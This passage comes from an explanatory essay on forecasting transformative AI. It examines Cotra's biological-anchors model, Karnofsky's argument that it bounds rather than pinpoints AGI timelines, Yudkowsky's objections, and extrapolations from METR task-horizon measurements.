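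The calculation needs a target length, but it doesn't need a halving time or a figure for the compute that AGI requires. As in Yudkowsky's joke about the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world, the forecaster can measure the trend but has to guess where it must end. A bad guess matters less here, though, because a target that is ten times too short makes the forecast only about a year and a half too early. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, guessed that AI would start to improve itself seriously at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. It adds that the corresponding value on METR's scale could be quite different.

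The forecaster must also assume that METR's tasks represent real work. The tasks have clear goals and results that a tester can score, while a month in a real job often includes unclear instructions, other people and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks. A model with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a much shorter one at work. But anyone can check this kind of forecast against new models within months, which comes closer to the test Yudkowsky wanted compute-based forecasts to pass.

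These forecasts still depend on an estimate of required compute. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's measurements to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model starts from a chosen time horizon for this system and converts it into the effective compute needed to reach it. The group infers this requirement from recent AI models instead of from the brain.

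This conversion makes the forecast much less sensitive to the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Redwood Research's calculation covers four years, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the growth in task length requires about 4.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If they improve 6x a year, it requires 5.3, but effective compute also grows faster, so the forecast date is the same. An error in the algorithmic rate cancels out as long as the past trends continue.

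The rate of algorithmic progress no longer cancels out if compute growth slows, which is one reason Redwood Research doubts the four-year extrapolation. If physical compute growth falls to 1.9x a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate as before, the four years become about five and a half with 3x algorithmic progress a year, and about five with 6x. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute, the four years become eight.

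## Reading the forecast as an upper bound

Cotra's median now looks roughly twenty years too late. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, argued that people should expect the forecast to err in this direction. He read it as an estimate of when one very expensive way of building transformative AI becomes affordable. If researchers find a cheaper way, transformative AI arrives earlier, and they can ignore any way that is more expensive. Karnofsky therefore saw the likelihood of an unknown future method as a reason to expect AGI before Cotra's date, rather than to reject the date, as Yudkowsky did.

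### Why a new method can only bring the date forward

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky denies that Cotra assumed AGI would come from present methods. He quotes a passage where she considers other routes, including some unrelated to modern machine learning. She wrote that by the time AGI is affordable through her own route, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route".

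Suppose route i requires R_i(t) FLOP in year t. Developers have enough compute for AGI once the available amount reaches the lowest of these requirements:

A(t) ≥ min(R_1(t), R_2(t), …)

If R_1 is the compute requirement for Cotra's route, the minimum across all routes can't be higher than R_1, so the true date can't be later than the date for her route. The forecaster doesn't have to graph the minimum, which Yudkowsky says nobody can do. In Cotra's central case, available compute reaches the requirement around 2044. If somebody in 2030 finds a method that needs a thousand times less compute, the date moves to about 2036, but finding one that needs a thousand times more leaves it at 2044.

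This holds only if Cotra's route works and nothing except compute delays it. In terms of probability, the argument gives a lower limit:

P(AGI by year Y) ≥ P(route affordable by Y) × w

Here w is the probability that developers who can afford the route also get it to work by year Y. Cotra's forecast for 2052 is 50%. If w is 80%, her route contributes 40%, and other routes would have to succeed in a sixth of the cases where hers does not to bring the total back to 50%. If w is only 50%, her route contributes 25%, and the others would have to succeed in a third of those cases.

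Cotra weighed these two corrections against each other by judgement. She expected her model to give too high a probability for years as early as 2025, because datasets, safety testing or regulation could delay developers who already had enough compute. She expected it to give too low a probability for years as late as 2075, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different path by then. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low overall. She treated the probabilities as a "rough central estimate", so although her report includes the bounding argument, it doesn't present her median as a bound.

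### Karnofsky's probabilities

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's forecast. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI in one enormous run of trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become useful first and to attract money and attention. As businesses adopted them, developers would collect data on how people work with AI, and the systems would gradually take on broader tasks. He contrasts the forecast with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra left out influences that almost everybody expects to matter, such as the difficulty of setting up training tasks.

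He still thinks her calculation limits which probabilities are reasonable.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a great deal of computation per attempt. They would also have had forty years to improve algorithms and collect data, about the time that has passed since the Apple IIe home computer came out. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Every argument he had heard for 2036 depended on several uncertain things going right. For instance, long tasks might require too much compute, or fifteen years might be too short to assemble the training data.

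These probabilities aren't limits in the strict sense of the formula. If Cotra's figures were too low, as the bounding argument implies, Karnofsky's should be higher. Instead, he gives two-thirds for 2100 where she gave almost 80%, and he reaches 50% eight years later than she did. He says that if he would be "mildly surprised" by something not happening, he would normally give it a 60 to 65% chance. For transformative AI he lowered this to 50%, because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. This adjustment comes from his general caution about forecasts, and it more than cancels the allowance for routes that need less compute.

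### Whether the route would work

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky made one direct argument against the idea of a soft upper bound. He suspected that if the exact GPT design were scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with the techniques of the time, its loss would level off soon after GPT-3. The result would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so he was guessing both how it would behave and where the limit was.

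If he was right, w is close to zero for the design Cotra started from, and the date when a developer can afford to scale it up isn't an upper bound. Moravec's forecast shows how such a bound can fail. Computers reached his figure in the 2000s, but that wasn't enough with any method people knew. Karnofsky, who dates the forecast to 2010–2020, thinks it was impressive for 1988, when most people would have said that AI was a long way off. It may have been a good rough guess, but nobody could have relied on it as an upper bound.

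Yudkowsky calls the assumption that the GPT design could work tentative and probably false. Karnofsky replies that he doesn't think the exact design would be enough either, but he considers something "not too far off" a strong contender, given decades of further invention and better training tasks. He calls a slightly modified version of the assumption tentative and probably true.

Yudkowsky's guess about the unchanged design is untested, because nobody has carried out the experiment he described. By Cotra's formula, training a brain-sized network takes about 10^30 FLOP even at the shortest horizon, which is millions of times what GPT-3 took. But his guess has been a poor guide to where deep learning would stall. Models have improved far beyond GPT-4 and are still Transformers trained by gradient descent. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, rose 16 points between Claude 3.7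 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which came well after GPT-4.

Developers got there by scaling and by improving their training data, dividing compute better between model size and text, and adding reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is close to what Karnofsky expected, and it makes a high w more plausible for his modified version of the route. It can't show that the improvements will continue all the way to AGI. Yudkowsky allowed that deep learning might remain the leading method "right up until the end of the world", but only if the end came before 2030.

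### Compute without suitable training tasks

A commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, raised a different difficulty with the route. Predicting the next word is a convenient training task because people have already written so much text, but nobody knew whether that text contained enough information to teach a model everything that transformative work requires. If it didn't, developers could have all the compute in Cotra's forecast and still lack suitable training data.

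Kokotajlo thought money would solve much of the data problem. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend a tenth as much to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build training tasks. Greghb answered that such examples come from problems where data are easy to make. Translations and labelled videos are cheap to order, but a training task that captures the structure of scientific research may not be. Another commenter, who defended Cotra's estimates, found this objection stronger than the points Yudkowsky emphasized, but still expected researchers to focus on data once compute was plentiful, and to find a way to get it within several decades if one existed.

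Developers have since bought and filtered large amounts of training data, and Anson Ho suspects that better data explain most of the recent gains in efficiency. This supports Kokotajlo's position for the tasks that models have learned so far. But experts can write and mark a mathematics problem in hours, while a research project may take years to show whether it was worth doing. The horizon length in Cotra's model accounts for the computation that such slow feedback requires, but not for the work of producing the feedback.

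### What a distant bound says about cheaper methods

Even if a route to AGI would certainly work, it may need so much computation that the amount seems irrelevant to real plans. Yudkowsky calls his figure for evolution, 10^43 operations, "just not a relevant fact". Karnofsky finds that hard to understand, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, though he accepts that 10^43 would be a poor median.

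In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one critic asked what important claim anybody could base on Cotra's estimate that evolution took 10^43 operations. A hypothetical computer using the sun's entire output would need about three months to perform that many, and the critic expected AGI to come long before such a machine. The critic thought no argument in Cotra's forecast would meaningfully change if she had estimated 10^60 operations instead.

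Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment. Suppose every country bans AI experiments that use more than ten times the compute of the largest existing run, and somebody then proves that a hundred times the compute of that run would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody could legally use that much, but AGI should still seem closer than it did before the proof, because if a hundredfold increase is enough, a tenfold increase might also be enough, or might become enough after a decade of research. Knowing that some amount of compute is enough rules out the possibility that AGI needs far more, so the probability previously assigned to larger amounts has to move to smaller ones, including some that developers will reach.

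The critic replied that the example depends on its small numbers. Programmers often make an existing method ten times more efficient, but an improvement by a factor of 10^10 is almost miraculous and usually comes from a different class of algorithm, whose compute needs are unrelated to the old one's. We would then learn no more about a method that needs 10^30 operations from knowing that brute-force evolution works with 10^43 than from knowing that it works with 10^70. Kokotajlo maintained that at least 90% of the probability should lie below 10^43. Anyone who disagrees must think that a large company with 10^43 operations and several years to use them would probably still need the kind of idea that comes along once in a decade or more.

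Another commenter used numbers to show why the bound is useful. If 20 orders of magnitude separate the present from an amount of compute known to be sufficient, and nothing else is known, each order has about a 5% chance of containing the amount required, or 2.5% if the gap is 40 orders. If 10^23 FLOP isn't enough and 10^43 is, the natural first guess for the median is 10^33. The critic was surprised that anyone would accept this, and asked if four more orders of magnitude would bring a 20% chance of AGI. The commenter said yes, as a starting estimate for someone with no other evidence, and thought it was still better than most communities' estimates.

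Under this rule, the distance of the bound matters. Moving it from 10^43 to 10^60 FLOP raises the median requirement from 10^33 to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which delays the median date by about 22 years at the rates in Cotra's central case. However, this result holds only if the probability is spread evenly. The critic has good reason to doubt that for large gaps, because the move from simulated evolution to gradient descent was a change of method rather than a long series of small efficiency gains. This objection does not refute Kokotajlo's more modest claim that proving some amount of compute is enough should bring expectations forward at least a little, even if nobody can say how the probability should be distributed below that amount.

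The exact amount of computation evolution used has little effect on Cotra's forecast. She gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight, and that anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. If evolution had used so much computation that this chance fell to zero, her probability for 2100 would have dropped by only about five percentage points.

### Slower progress in hardware

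In March 2022, Matthew Barnett criticised the bound on different grounds, arguing on Twitter that Cotra's high probability for this century depends on hardware and algorithms improving quickly for many more decades. She had assumed that hardware efficiency, the computation a dollar buys, doubles every 2.5 years, while the recent pace was closer to 3.5 years.

In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky pointed to a conservative variant of the forecast in Cotra's report. It uses the 3.5-year doubling time and limits hardware efficiency to four orders of magnitude above its level at the time. Several other assumptions are also more pessimistic than in her main forecast. The weighted average still gives a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2100, and the evolution anchor is the only anchor that gives less.

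At a doubling every 3.5 years, efficiency reaches that limit in about 46 years, in the second half of the 2060s, and then stops improving. A forecaster can therefore accept that computing will stop getting cheaper well before 2100 and still give transformative AI about even odds of arriving this century. But the variant moves the median from 2052 to 2100. It supports the claim that AGI could well arrive this century, but it also shows that the method does little to establish which decade. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's doubt either, because it uses pessimistic assumptions about hardware but keeps the assumption that enough compute would produce transformative AI.

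Karnofsky thought the variant too pessimistic. If hardware improved slowly, he expected developers to put more effort into software and specialised chips, so a forecaster shouldn't slow one trend and leave the others unchanged. His objection holds only if researchers can make up for scarce compute with more work, and the evidence on that is inconclusive.

### Planning with a bound

A date by which AGI will probably exist helps counter the view that AGI is too remote to think about, which was Karnofsky's main purpose. He wanted to know how seriously to take the possibility that this century is the most important in history, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2060 helps answer that even if AGI arrives in 2035.

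The same figure is little help to someone choosing between a project that produces results in five years and one that takes twenty. AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2055 both fit a bound of 2060. To choose, a planner needs to know how far ahead of the bound AGI is likely to come, which depends on less compute-intensive methods that the bounding argument leaves unspecified. Karnofsky accepts this limit, saying that Cotra's report gives people who expect AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology no argument for changing their minds. Faster measured progress in algorithms moves the bound earlier but doesn't show how far ahead of it AGI will come.

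An upper bound is also hard to test. If AGI arrives in 2030, bounds of 2060 and 2100 would both have been correct. The corrected dates in the 2030s are therefore compatible with Karnofsky's reading, though they count against Cotra's median as a central estimate. Evidence against an upper bound would come only if developers had the required compute for a long time and still failed to build AGI, and by then the planner would have acted.

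One commenter on his reply added that the burden of proof changes when someone uses a forecast to make a decision. Someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive may reasonably demand more evidence for an early date. But someone deciding whether to prepare risks more by assuming a late date, because preparations made too early often keep some of their value, while a person who waits until the upper bound may have no time left to prepare.
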